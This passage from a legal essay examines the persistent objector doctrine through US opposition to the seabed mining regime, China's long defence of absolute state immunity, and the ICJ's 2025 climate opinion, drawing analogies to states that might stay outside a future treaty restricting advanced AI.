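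The objectors won concessions in 1994, when an agreement on implementing Part XI changed its financial and decision-making rules to meet the complaints of developed countries. The agreement's preamble still reaffirmed the common heritage principle. President Clinton signed the agreement, which applied provisionally to every signatory that did not opt out. Unlike Morocco, the United States did not opt out, so it was a provisional member of the Authority until 16 November 1998.

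Up to this point, events fit Charney's theory that states object mainly to bargain over a rule's content. The other seven states accepted the bargain and joined the Convention. The United States did not, because the Senate never gave its approval. The Authority's members still allow for the United States to join. When they elected Italy to the Council in July 2026, they recorded that Italy would give up its seat if the United States became a member.

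### Mixed signals, 1998 to 2023

After 1998 the United States attended the Authority's meetings as an observer. Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all favoured joining the Convention, while officials quietly maintained the old reservation. In 2007 Deputy Secretary of State John Negroponte told Congress that the "traditional uses" Reagan had accepted as custom did not include seabed mining, and the government repeated the point in its 2010 digest of its legal practice.

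NOAA also kept renewing exploration licences. It had issued four in 1984. The holders surrendered two, in 1997 and 1999, and Lockheed Martin kept the others. None of the four led to work at sea, according to Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, who also cites a 2012 letter in which Lockheed's chairman told the Senate that investment in seabed mining needed clear rights under the Convention.

In September 2016, during talks on a treaty to protect marine life on the high seas, the American delegation submitted a paper opposing the extension of the common heritage concept to the genetic material of marine organisms. But the delegation wrote that the United States supported applying the concept to minerals in the Area, "as is clearly articulated in the Law of the Sea Convention". In 2023 the United States signed the resulting treaty, which lists common heritage in Article 7 among the principles that guide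 its parties.

### The 2025 executive order

On 27 March 2025, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would apply for mining permits under the 1980 Act. Two of its other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration contracts with the Authority. The Authority's Council was in session at the time, and governments from every region condemned the plan there, while the American observers said nothing.

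Four weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14285. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to speed up exploration licences and commercial recovery permits "in areas beyond national jurisdiction", in a manner "consistent with applicable law".

The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, responded within days that the Convention forbids such mining. The law firm Steptoe reports in *US Deep-Sea Mineral Mining Efforts Put It at Odds with International Authority* that she also recalled thirty years of reliable American participation as an observer. A Chinese official said the order "violates international law and harms the overall interests of the international community", according to the Heritage Foundation's *Trump's Interest in Deep-Sea Mining in the Face of Global Pressure*. The European Commission also questioned the order's legality. The news site Common Dreams reported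 that Brazil, France and China objected at once when the United States told the Authority's Assembly in July 2025 that Part XI did not bind it.

According to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining*, the agency went ahead and issued a rule on 21 January 2026 that revised its regulations for licence and permit applications. On 28 April it found that The Metals Company's combined application for a licence and a permit fully complied with the Act's requirements. Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery* distinguishes this finding from approval. Schuler (2026) reported in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that another firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., had passed an earlier-stage check by June.

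By October, companies had applied for or obtained American rights in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone over an area about half as large as the one the Authority has designated for mining there, according to *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, an analysis by the news organization Mongabay published in The Maritime Executive. The analysis found that some American claims overlap with the Authority's contracts, its reserved areas and each other. Delegates in Jamaica put the overlap with the reserved areas at about 80,000 square kilometres. Mongabay knew of no other country that accepts such applications unilaterally.

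Two conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September over its certification of a Metals Company exploration application, the first since Trump took office. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) accuses the agency of withholding documents from the public. On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA has never issued a permit for commercial extraction.

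The leases reported in November raise a different legal question because they cover American federal waters, which are outside the Authority's control. A company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of these waters (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). On 30 November a federal court halted the administration's Pacific mining plans because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered marine life (Common Dreams, *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US Law*, 2026). The court applied the US Endangered Species Act, not the law of the sea.

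### The Authority's pressure on the company

The Authority cannot discipline the United States, but it has contracts with two of The Metals Company's subsidiaries. In July 2025 its Council opened an inquiry into contractors that might be breaching their obligations. One of the subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources, called the decision unlawful. In June 2026 both subsidiaries sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. These were the chamber's first contentious cases, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

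Nauru Ocean Resources asked the judges to suspend the inquiry. The judges did not, but on 18 July they unanimously ordered the Authority to respect due process and to explain its questions well enough for the company to answer them (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). Within days the Council extended the company's exploration contract, although several European governments insisted that this did not limit what the Authority might do after the inquiry. The parent company's American applications cover many of the same areas as the exploration contracts (Mongabay, *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract*, 2026).

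Members also discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the Convention. They could not agree, but arranged for Malta to lead work on draft questions between sessions. The Assembly is to consider the resulting compilation of views at its next session, in July 2027. No court has ruled on the central dispute.

Members of an AI treaty could apply similar pressure to a company based in a holdout state if the company also had laboratories, data centres or licences in their territory. The members would need procedures that could withstand a legal challenge from the company.

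### Whether the ban on unilateral mining is custom

Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that the regime in Part XI of the Convention is customary law. He says that the Convention's members generally regard Part XI as applying to everybody, and that a regime for a shared space is largely useless if outsiders may ignore it. He notes that the other seven parties to the 1984 understanding have since joined the Convention. Even if only parts of the regime have become custom, he is certain that the ban on unilateral mining in Article 137(3) is one of them. Edwin Egede, in *2025 Executive Order on Seabed Mining*, agrees and adds that the order contradicts itself because it refers to "applicable law", which in the United States includes custom. Egede is a professor at Cardiff and sits on one of the Authority's commissions, but writes in a personal capacity.

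In July 2025 the United States replied with the Baxter paradox, without naming it. It argued that states take part in the Authority's work because the Convention entitles or obliges them to, so their participation cannot show *opinio juris*. It also argued that if Part XI were custom, states outside the Convention would have a right to sit in the Authority as members, and nobody has ever recognized such a right. This second argument defeats only the claim that all of Part XI is custom. A customary rule that only forbids mining outside the international system would not imply a right to vote in the Authority, and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho already concedes that custom does not cover an organization's internal procedures.

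The lack of state practice is a bigger problem for the ban's supporters. No state has licensed commercial mining in the Area, but Greenberg Traurig attributes the weak demand for American permits to missing technology, poor environmental data and bad economics. Under the *Lotus* reasoning, holding back for such reasons does not show a legal duty to do so. Most states that hold back are also parties to the treaty, which explains their conduct without a customary rule.

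Other governments' protests to the United States are evidence of custom if they accuse it of breaking a rule other than the Convention, and not all of them are clear about that. In July 2026 France and Spain argued that unilateral mining is outside international law because the Authority has exclusive control of the Area, which sounds like an argument from the treaty. Still, the accusations have come from all regions, and the United States has little support from other governments. According to a presentation published by the Environmental Law Institute, a tribunal would probably find a violation. That seems right for the narrow ban, though the evidence is mostly statements.

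The United States might answer that it is a specially affected state, and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho accepts that its technology makes it one. But China, Germany, France and South Korea also have a large stake in seabed mining, and they are members of the regime.

### Whether the United States is a persistent objector

If the ban is customary law, the American government needs the persistent objector exemption, which it has not clearly claimed. In 2025 it stated that it "has never considered" Part XI to be customary law and that its position has been "clear and consistent" for over forty years. Egede reads this as an appeal to the persistent objector rule. Strictly, the statement only denies that the customary rule exists, much as the three Western powers did in 2017 over nuclear weapons. The 1982 declaration better supports a claim to the exemption because it rejected any effect of the common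 heritage concept on the lawfulness of mining.

Egede calls the United States an "inconsistent objector". Some of the acts he and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho rely on damage the US claim to be a persistent objector more than others. The 1970 vote does little harm, since it came before any rule had formed and the delegates explained it in 1982. The presidents' attempts to join the Convention also do little harm, because a government can want to join a treaty without thinking that its rules already apply. The Bush administration made this point in 2007 while it supported accession.

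Provisional membership of the Authority is more awkward for the United States. It could reply, as it has argued about other members, that what a state does under a treaty is not evidence of custom. That would keep those four years from counting as acceptance of a customary rule, but would not make them an objection. The American list of past declarations has nothing between Reagan's statement of 1983 and Negroponte's testimony of 2007, and it omits both the 1994 signature and the provisional membership. A customary ban most plausibly formed during those 24 years, when the other industrial states were joining the Convention. Licence renewals partly fill the gap, but in Green's view conduct cannot replace a stated objection, and these licences produced no mining.

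The 2016 paper is the most damaging document for the United States. US lawyers could argue that the delegation was writing about genetic resources, and that "as articulated" in the Convention means the principle applies only to the Convention's members. But the sentence supports the principle without stating either limit, and the delegation submitted it in writing to other governments. If one explicit contradiction is enough to defeat an objection, as Green finds, this sentence could defeat the US objection. If the United States abandoned its objection in that paper after the ban had become customary law, its 2025 statement came too late to revive it.

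A judge who followed *Fisheries* would be more forgiving of a few contradictions over forty years, and the Commission asks only that objections be "consistent overall". The American claim is arguable on that standard. It still looks weaker than the objections to other law-of-the-sea rules that Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites for comparison, such as Turkey's rejection of the twelve-mile territorial sea.

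The 1994 signature also creates a problem unrelated to customary law. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. This duty covers signatories that are not yet bound. It therefore applies to the United States even though, as American defenders point out, no state can become bound by the 1994 agreement without also accepting the Convention. The United States has never withdrawn its signature, although it could do so with a letter. A government that signed an AI treaty and then changed its mind would be wise to send such a letter before licensing work the treaty prohibits.

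Cavalcanti de Mello Filho also argues that the common heritage principle is peremptory and so allows no objectors. He points out that Article 311(6) of the Convention forbids its parties to make agreements that depart from the principle. But that article binds only the parties, and the principle is not among the eight peremptory norms listed in the Commission's annex. Egede shares his view but calls the point problematic and does not pursue it.

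### What an American permit would be worth

Even a successful objection would leave American miners' claims unprotected. The 1980 Act claims no sovereignty over the seabed, so its permits give no right under international law to keep foreign companies off a site. The Congressional Research Service has warned that holders of American licences would have no legal recourse to protect their claims unless the United States joined the Convention. Coalter Lathrop, an ocean law expert quoted by Duke Law (2026), thinks unilateral mining could also endanger other American interests. The United States wants other states to treat the Convention's navigation rules as customary law while it rejects the mining rules in the same text.

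Selling the metal might be harder than mining it. Members must not recognize title to minerals taken outside Part XI, and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that companies that knowingly bought them could face civil liability. An AI treaty could include a similar clause requiring its members to refuse to license, buy or grant patents on anything produced by a prohibited system. Even if a holdout were exempt from the ban, that exemption would not oblige members to trade with it.

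## China's objection to limits on state immunity

For decades China maintained that a state could not be sued in another state's courts unless it consented, while most other countries came to allow suits over commercial dealings. China's position was much clearer than the American one on seabed mining, and Hong Kong's government pleaded persistent objection on China's behalf. In 2011 Hong Kong's highest court gave effect to China's policy because Hong Kong is part of China, and did not rely on the persistent objector rule. China abandoned the policy in 2023.

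### From absolute to restrictive immunity

State immunity stops the courts of one country from hearing cases against another. The traditional reason is that sovereign states are equals, so none may judge another. Absolute immunity covers commercial acts as well as governmental ones. If a government ordered cement and refused to pay, the seller could sue it in a foreign court only with its consent. Under restrictive immunity, a foreign state is still immune for governmental acts, such as expelling an ambassador, but can be sued over commercial ones.

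The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal's *Congo v. FG Hemisphere* (2011) traces how British and American law moved from absolute to restrictive immunity. In 1938 an English judge still described absolute immunity as settled law. As governments went into trade, the rule seemed increasingly unfair to the people who traded with them. The US State Department adopted the restrictive approach in 1952, and Congress enacted it in 1976. English judges followed in 1975, in an appeal from Hong Kong about a ship, and went further in 1977, in a case about a Nigerian bank that would not pay for cement. Parliament then passed the State Immunity Act 1978, which Britain extended to Hong Kong. Lord Denning, who supported the change in 1977, admitted that the world's courts had "no consensus whatever" about how far immunity went.

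Unlike a ban, restrictive immunity mostly relieves states of a duty. Courts that once had to turn away every suit against a foreign state may now hear the commercial ones, but a state may still grant broader immunity. China therefore hardly needed an exemption to keep its own courts closed to such suits, though it did need one to insist that foreign courts give it absolute immunity. Its objection seems to have achieved little on that point. In one American case, investors claimed almost $90 billion on bonds that a Chinese government had issued in 1913. The Chinese embassy asserted absolute immunity in January 2006. The judge dismissed the claim the next year, but on the grounds that the American statute gave him no jurisdiction and the investors had sued too late.

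A state that objected to an AI ban would be in the harder of these two positions, because it would be asking other governments to accept that it was not bound by a prohibition they all observed.

### The Congo's debt and the ministry's letters

In the 1980s a Yugoslav company, Energoinvest, provided credit for a hydroelectric plant and power lines in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Congo defaulted, and in 2003 arbitrators in Paris and Zurich awarded Energoinvest about $30 million plus interest. FG Hemisphere, an American firm that deals in distressed debt, bought the awards and looked for Congolese assets to collect from. In April 2008 China Railway Group announced that its Hong Kong subsidiaries would pay $221 million in entry fees for a mining project in the Congo. FG Hemisphere asked the Hong Kong courts to let it collect from those fees. If state immunity was absolute,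 the courts could not hear the claim unless the Congo had waived it.

Hong Kong's Secretary for Justice intervened on the Congo's side and gave the judges three letters from the Chinese foreign ministry's local office. In November 2008 the ministry wrote that absolute immunity was China's "consistent and principled position", that Chinese courts had never entertained a case against a foreign state, and that China had never accepted the jurisdiction of foreign courts over itself. In May 2009 it explained why China had signed a UN convention that adopts the restrictive approach.

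Hong Kong's Court of Appeal nevertheless ruled for FG Hemisphere in February 2010, by two judges to one. The majority saw no sign that restrictive immunity in Hong Kong would harm China's sovereignty. In August 2010 the ministry wrote again to say that it would. It said foreign governments would complain to Beijing, as the Congo already had, and might retaliate against Chinese property abroad. It also said investors who bought the debts of poor African countries would have another place to sue. The ministry warned that if part of China adopted restrictive immunity, China's own position "would be open to question".

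That last worry makes sense because a persistent objector must be consistent, and other states could cite a Hong Kong judgment as Chinese practice. A federal state that rejected an AI treaty could face a similar problem if one of its provinces outlawed the research the treaty bans and declared that international law required it to.

### What the judges decided

On 8 June 2011 the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal ruled three to two for the Congo. The majority reasoned that immunity concerns relations between states, and that Hong Kong's constitution, the Basic Law, reserves foreign affairs to the central government. Hong Kong is a "local administrative region" without sovereignty, so it could not have a doctrine of immunity different from China's, and its inherited colonial common law had to be adapted to this status. The majority treated the ministry's letters as authoritative statements of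 China's policy, much as British and American courts had often deferred to their own governments on foreign affairs. It also found that before the 1997 handover China had declined to let Hong Kong replace the British statute with a local version.

The ruling was provisional because the judges first had to ask the Standing Committee of China's legislature to interpret the Basic Law. The Standing Committee answered that the principles of state immunity should apply uniformly throughout China, according to a summary by the legal publisher Mondaq. The court followed that interpretation in its final judgment in September 2011.

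The Secretary for Justice had also argued from international law. He disputed that restrictive immunity had become custom, and added that even if it had, China had objected throughout the period when the rule was forming. He argued that Hong Kong's common law could absorb only customs that bound China, so it could not absorb this one. FG Hemisphere replied that China had joined many treaties that reflect restrictive immunity, and questioned whether objecting could exempt a state at all. The majority had already decided the case on constitutional grounds and did not consider it necessary "to enter upon that question".

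China's strongest support on this point came from Justice Bokhary, who dissented and would have let the creditor proceed. He wrote that if he had to decide, he would accept that China had been a persistent objector. But he expressly left open whether persistent objection has legal effect, and he held that Hong Kong's own common law recognised only restrictive immunity, whatever China's position. The three judges who upheld immunity did not rely on the persistent objector rule, so lawyers who cite the *Congo* case as a victory for the rule are claiming too much.

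Bokhary also drew his conclusion from the ministry's letters, which was generous to China because the ministry wrote them for this lawsuit, between 2008 and 2010. A state cannot prove that it objected in time by saying so afterwards. The majority did cite older evidence, including an American case in which China had claimed absolute immunity by 1986, but by then the United States had followed the restrictive approach for more than thirty years. An international tribunal would look for Chinese protests from the decades when the rule was forming, and it would have to decide when that period ended. A government that expects to plead persistent objection over AI should keep dated records of its statements from the start.

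### The signature of 2005

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property in 2004. China took part in the negotiations, supported the adoption, and signed the convention on 14 September 2005. By the time of the *Congo* case, China had not ratified the convention, and it had not come into force.

Justice Reyes, who heard the case first, thought the signature weakened China's claim to have a clear position. He reasoned that a government that signed must at least have accepted "the wisdom of the provisions therein". The ministry answered that China had signed to support the effort to coordinate states' conflicting practices, that the final text was a compromise China did not find wholly satisfactory, and that its position had not changed. The majority in the Court of Final Appeal agreed with the ministry. They pointed out that a state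 may sign a treaty and then wait to see whether enough others join, and that the Chinese embassy in Washington had continued to assert absolute immunity in 2006, 2009 and 2010.

The majority was probably right that the signature did not end China's policy. It is harder to say whether it would have broken a persistent objection. Like West Germany in the *North Sea* case, China was not bound by a treaty it had only signed, but a persistent objector must also avoid endorsing the rule. Under Green's strict view of consistency, voting for a text that contains the rule and then signing it could well defeat the objection. Under the International Law Commission's looser test, it would count strongly in China's favour that its embassy claimed absolute immunity again only four months after the signature.

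The treaties that FG Hemisphere cited are less of a problem. A state may waive its immunity even when that immunity is absolute, and the majority understood China's treaties as specific waivers. A state that accepted AI limits in a bilateral agreement could similarly say that it was making a bargain with one partner and not acknowledging a general rule.

When the ministry explained the signature, it did not mention any statement made that day to reserve China's position on customary law, though such a statement would have been easy to make.

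### Why China changed course

On 1 September 2023 the Standing Committee adopted the Foreign State Immunity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2024. The law replaces absolute immunity with the restrictive theory that most other countries follow (Dodge 2024, *The Foreign State Immunity Law of the People's Republic of China*). Private parties can now sue foreign states in Chinese courts over certain commercial activities, and may in some cases collect from those states' commercial assets. Transnational Litigation Blog's *China Adopts Restrictive Theory of Foreign State Immunity* (2023) describes China as having been the most important adherent of absolute immunity.

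HSF Kramer's *PRC adopts commercial exception to state immunity* (2023) reports that the foreign ministry's stated aim was to improve China's system in line with international practice. That does not explain why China had resisted that practice for so long. Reciprocity probably had a good deal to do with the change. Foreign courts were already hearing commercial claims against states, including China, whether or not China accepted their right to do so. By keeping its own courts closed to such claims, China protected foreign governments that defaulted on Chinese companies and got little in return. In 2010 the ministry had argued that absolute immunity safeguarded Chinese property abroad, but this was true only in countries that still granted it, and their number was shrinking.

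The change also reversed the practical effect of the *Congo* case. Hong Kong has to follow China's doctrine, so it must now apply the restrictive one. Mondaq reports that an official of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission confirmed this for Hong Kong and Macau in an interview immediately after the law's adoption. A creditor in FG Hemisphere's position could now at least argue that its claim was commercial.

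Charney asked in 1985 for an example of an objector that kept its status after a rule was well accepted. China comes closer to that example than Japan or the United States did in the fishing disputes. It maintained its objection until 2023, long after most states had changed their position. But it did so mainly in its own courts, where it hardly needed an exemption, and it eventually gave way, as Charney predicted. A later Chinese government could repeal the law and close its courts to suits against foreign states again, but on the Commission's account it could not revive the old objection to claim absolute immunity abroad.

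China gained less from its objection as more states adopted restrictive immunity. A state exempt from an AI ban could instead gain more as others complied, because it would have fewer competitors. It might then object for longer than China did, and other governments would have more reason to pressure it.

### The rule in other national courts

National judges have sometimes endorsed the persistent objector rule in general terms. In *Siderman de Blake v. Argentina* (1992), quoted in *Incoherent and Ineffective*, an American appeals court wrote that a state that persistently objects to a norm other states accept "is not bound by that norm". It is rarer for a government to plead the rule and the judges to examine what it did to qualify for the exemption.

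Hong Kong's Court of Appeal considered the persistent objector rule in *C v Director of Immigration* (2011). Asylum seekers argued that custom forbade Hong Kong to return refugees to countries where they faced persecution, even though the 1951 Refugee Convention did not extend to the territory. The government relied on persistent objection as part of its defence. Green cites the judgment to support his view that conduct cannot replace a stated objection. On that reasoning, a long-standing policy of refusing asylum would not be enough without a declared legal position.

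In the Agent Orange litigation, the United States relied on its "persistent and consistent public pronouncements" that custom did not prohibit chemical herbicides, citing them in a statement of interest filed in New York on 12 January 2005. It was therefore treating repeated denials that a rule existed as objections to the rule. If that is correct, its claim on seabed mining is stronger than it looks, because there too it has mostly denied that any customary ban exists. No court has confirmed that such denials count as objections. The district court dismissed the Vietnamese plaintiffs' case in 2005, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2008. Both found that the plaintiffs had not shown that international law prohibited the spraying, so neither needed to decide whether the United States was exempt.

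The US government intervened in that case although it was not a defendant. If people harmed by a prohibited AI system sued its developer in the holdout state's own courts, that state could file a similar statement. Its judges might well defer to the statement, as the Hong Kong majority deferred to the Chinese foreign ministry, but a court in a treaty state would not have the same reason to defer.

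## Climate change: older duties that bind states outside the treaties

A successful objection frees a state from one rule and leaves the rest of customary law in place. Under that law, a state must take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. The standard is due diligence, meaning reasonable care given the size of the risk and the state's means. In July 2025 the ICJ applied this duty to climate change and held that every state owes it, including states outside the climate treaties. If the duty also covers advanced AI, a state exempt from every new rule on AI would still have to supervise its laboratories with reasonable care.

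### From Trail Smelter to Pulp Mills

A metal smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur fumes across the border into Washington State, where they damaged crops and timber. The United States and Canada went to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and limited the smelter's emissions, but allowed it to keep operating.

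In *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case unrelated to pollution, the ICJ held that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines and had given no warning.

The ICJ later derived an environmental duty from this broad idea. In its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, it wrote that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. *Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned mills that Uruguay had authorized on a river it shares with Argentina. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that significantly damage another state's environment.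 It added that due diligence includes assessing the likely effects of a risky project beforehand. Uruguay had not given the required notice before authorizing the mills, but Argentina failed to prove unlawful pollution, so the one working mill stayed open.

The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) describes prevention as a duty of conduct. A state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but it does not have to succeed.

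### The opinion of July 2025

The UN General Assembly asked for the climate opinion in March 2023. It asked what international law obliges states to do about greenhouse gas emissions, and what follows if they fail. According to Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026), law students from several Pacific island states had started the campaign for the opinion, and the government of Vanuatu took it up.

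The states that took part generally agreed that custom contains a duty to prevent significant environmental harm but disagreed about its scope. Some argued that it covers only direct harm across a border, like the fumes from Trail, whereas climate change results from the accumulated emissions of every country. Some also argued that the climate treaties are carefully balanced compromises that displace any other rule on the subject. The opinion does not name these states, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) attributes the argument about the treaties to some high-emitting countries. The United States was among those that wanted the judges to treat the treaties as the main source of states' obligations.

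The judges rejected both arguments. They extended the duty to the climate by relying on the Court's sentence from 1996, which mentions areas beyond national control. This was a real step because, as Völkerrechtsblog points out, all the Court's judgments on the environmental duty had come from disputes about effects across a border. The judges presented the result as an old rule applied to a new problem, and at this point in the opinion they did not survey what governments had done about greenhouse gases or whether those governments had acted out of a sense of legal duty.

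On the second argument, they explained that a special rule displaces a general one only if the two conflict or the parties intended it to. They found neither a conflict nor such an intention. The Framework Convention on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement both refer to other rules of international law.

The Court concluded unanimously that custom requires all states to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and to cooperate in good faith to prevent it. According to Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025), both duties therefore apply whether or not a state has joined the climate treaties.

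Under the United Nations text, due diligence requires a state to have laws that limit emissions and to enforce them against private companies as well as public bodies. The state must also seek the scientific information it needs, assess the effects of especially significant projects, and sometimes notify and consult other governments. It may not delay action because the science is uncertain. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care a state must take, and a rich, well-organized state must do more than a poor one. The judges described the standard for the climate as "stringent".

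The duty to cooperate requires a state to make a good-faith effort to find some form of collective action, but it does not require the state to conclude any treaty. A government that negotiated and then rejected the text would therefore be in a better position than one that refused to talk.

### How a non-party can show that it complies

In paragraphs 313 to 315 of the opinion, the Court held that customary duties are the same for all states, but that the climate treaties set standards that help determine what care those duties require. A state that fully complies with the treaties in good faith probably, though not necessarily, also complies with custom in substance. A state outside the treaties may in some cases satisfy custom by cooperating with the members in an equivalent way. If it does not, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet its customary duties.

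Normally the state that alleges a breach has to prove it. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that the precautionary approach shifted the burden of proof to Uruguay, and the Court rejected the argument. The 2025 opinion therefore looks harsher on states outside the treaties than the earlier case law. But the opinion is advisory, and no contested case has yet tested how heavy this burden would be.

A treaty can affect a state that has not joined it, even if none of the treaty's provisions becomes customary law. In the climate opinion, judges consult the treaty provisions to decide what a careful state would do. They may also consult non-binding standards and the decisions of treaty conferences. Persistent objection is a poor defence here, because a state that has always rejected the treaty's rules can still be accused of breaking a different, older duty.

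A state outside the treaty could object that this lets the treaty bind it without its consent. The objection has some force, because having to either meet a standard or justify departing from it is close to an obligation. But the Court allowed a state to choose other means if it can prove that they are adequate. The Court was also discussing treaties that nearly every state had joined. A treaty with 40 members would be much weaker evidence of what reasonable care requires.

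### The vote of May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution backing the opinion by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica (2026) lists the eight as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. Internazionale reports that the United States had run a pressure campaign to make Vanuatu withdraw the text, and sees the result as a sign of American isolation. The American opposition was already public in March, when PINA's *Human Rights Watch urges UN Members to back Vanuatu Climate resolution* (2026) mentioned it.

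The eight votes are unlikely to exempt any state from the duty. If the duty always covered the climate, the votes came decades too late. If its extension to the climate was new, they might have been in time, but a vote without an explanation, like an unexplained refusal to join a treaty, leaves a government's position on customary law unclear.

The opinion has begun to influence national courts. Internazionale cites a ruling that the Dutch government was doing too little to protect the inhabitants of Bonaire, a Caribbean island. Because the Netherlands belongs to the climate treaties, the ruling does not test the position of a state outside them. The resolution is likely to serve as a reference point in future litigation, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*. PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026) reports that in November Vanuatu said the opinion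 must guide COP31, the year's UN climate conference.

### Whether the duty covers advanced AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law obliges states to regulate dangerous AI and reduce the risk that it causes human extinction. They rely mainly on precaution and the right to life, and cite cases about preventing harm in support.

The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and his co-authors consider it a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health and hazardous technologies. They acknowledge that others disagree. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as general or customary law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst would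 limit it to the environment.

The ICJ's opinion, which came out four months after their article, only partly supports their argument. The judges accepted that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". But they treated precaution as a guide to applying other rules. On that view, precaution does not oblige a state to regulate AI unless another duty already applies.

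Druzin and his colleagues trace that duty to the right to life, which they regard as both custom and treaty law. It requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies. The danger need not be immediate. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the UN Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years away, although it did not find that Australia had violated the right to life. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity causing it began on its territory. The European Court of Human Rights, however, has required a "real and immediate risk" to life in cases about protecting particular people from attack. An extinction risk that experts disagree about would not easily meet that test.

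The right to life has a practical advantage, because human rights courts and committees already hear complaints. The duty to prevent harm fits disputes between governments better, but a claimant would have to overcome several difficulties to apply it to AI.

#### Its environmental origins

The ICJ's recent statements of the duty all concern the environment. They cover a data centre's emissions, but a cyberattack by an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, or a pathogen someone designed with AI, would not obviously count as environmental harm.

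A state that wanted to extend the duty would start from *Corfu Channel*, which concerned harm to ships and sailors. It could add that the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities cover harm to people and property as well as the environment. But those articles apply only to risks that arise through an activity's physical consequences, which software may or may not have. *Corfu Channel* is also a narrow precedent, because Albania knew about a specific danger in a specific place, whereas a government that licenses AI research knows only that experts disagree about what the research may lead to.

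The standard of due diligence also applies outside environmental law. When the ICJ explained it in 2025, it quoted its 2007 judgment on preventing genocide. The duty to prevent genocide in that case came from a treaty, so the quotation shows that judges can apply the standard in other fields, but not that custom already imposes it on the home states of AI developers.

#### Evidence and causation

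The Court could call the risk to the climate "indisputably established" because it had the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. Druzin and colleagues concede that scientists have reached no consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe. The law professor John McGinnis, whose work they criticize, argues that regulation should for that reason wait until regulators know more, because it would sacrifice certain benefits to prevent speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts it when nobody can assign a probability to a potential catastrophe.

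The ICJ's approach gives the answer some support. Judges are to weigh the probability of harm together with its severity, so a small chance of an enormous harm could trigger the duty. They would still need more than conjecture, and would face a difficult decision if qualified experts disagreed.

Uncertain causation does not rule out responsibility, because the Court held that a state can be responsible for a breach whether or not the breach caused damage. So in principle, another government could complain about careless supervision of AI before an accident. Causation matters for compensation, which requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the injury. After an accident, that link might be easier to prove than for climate change if the harm came from a single laboratory, as it came from a single smelter at Trail. It would be much harder to prove if people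 in many countries had copied and modified the AI system.

#### Care, not a ban

A state can meet this duty and still allow dangerous work, as long as it takes care. The smelter at Trail and the mill in Uruguay both kept operating. In the climate opinion, the judges said that a state acts wrongfully when it fails to take the steps its duties require, not simply by emitting greenhouse gases.

Applied to AI, these duties would probably require a state to pass laws on testing and security, give inspectors the power to enforce them, assess risky projects before they begin, and consult other governments. The duties would apply even if private companies did the work, because the state would be answering for its own failure to regulate them. States might dislike consultation most, since it could involve telling rivals about a planned system. But a state that fulfilled these duties could keep developing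 AI that a treaty prohibited.

Members of the treaty would reply that some systems are too dangerous to build, however much care is taken. The climate opinion gives this argument some support, because the required care rises with the gravity of the harm and treaty standards help to define it. If most of the world had concluded that no known safeguard was adequate, an outsider that went ahead would have to explain why its own safeguards were. That requirement still falls far short of a customary ban. None of the cases from *Trail Smelter* to the climate opinion turned due diligence into a prohibition of a whole technology. The climate treaties that guided the Court mostly require effort and planning, which are easier to turn into a standard of care than a flat ban is.

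### Why a holdout would deny the duty

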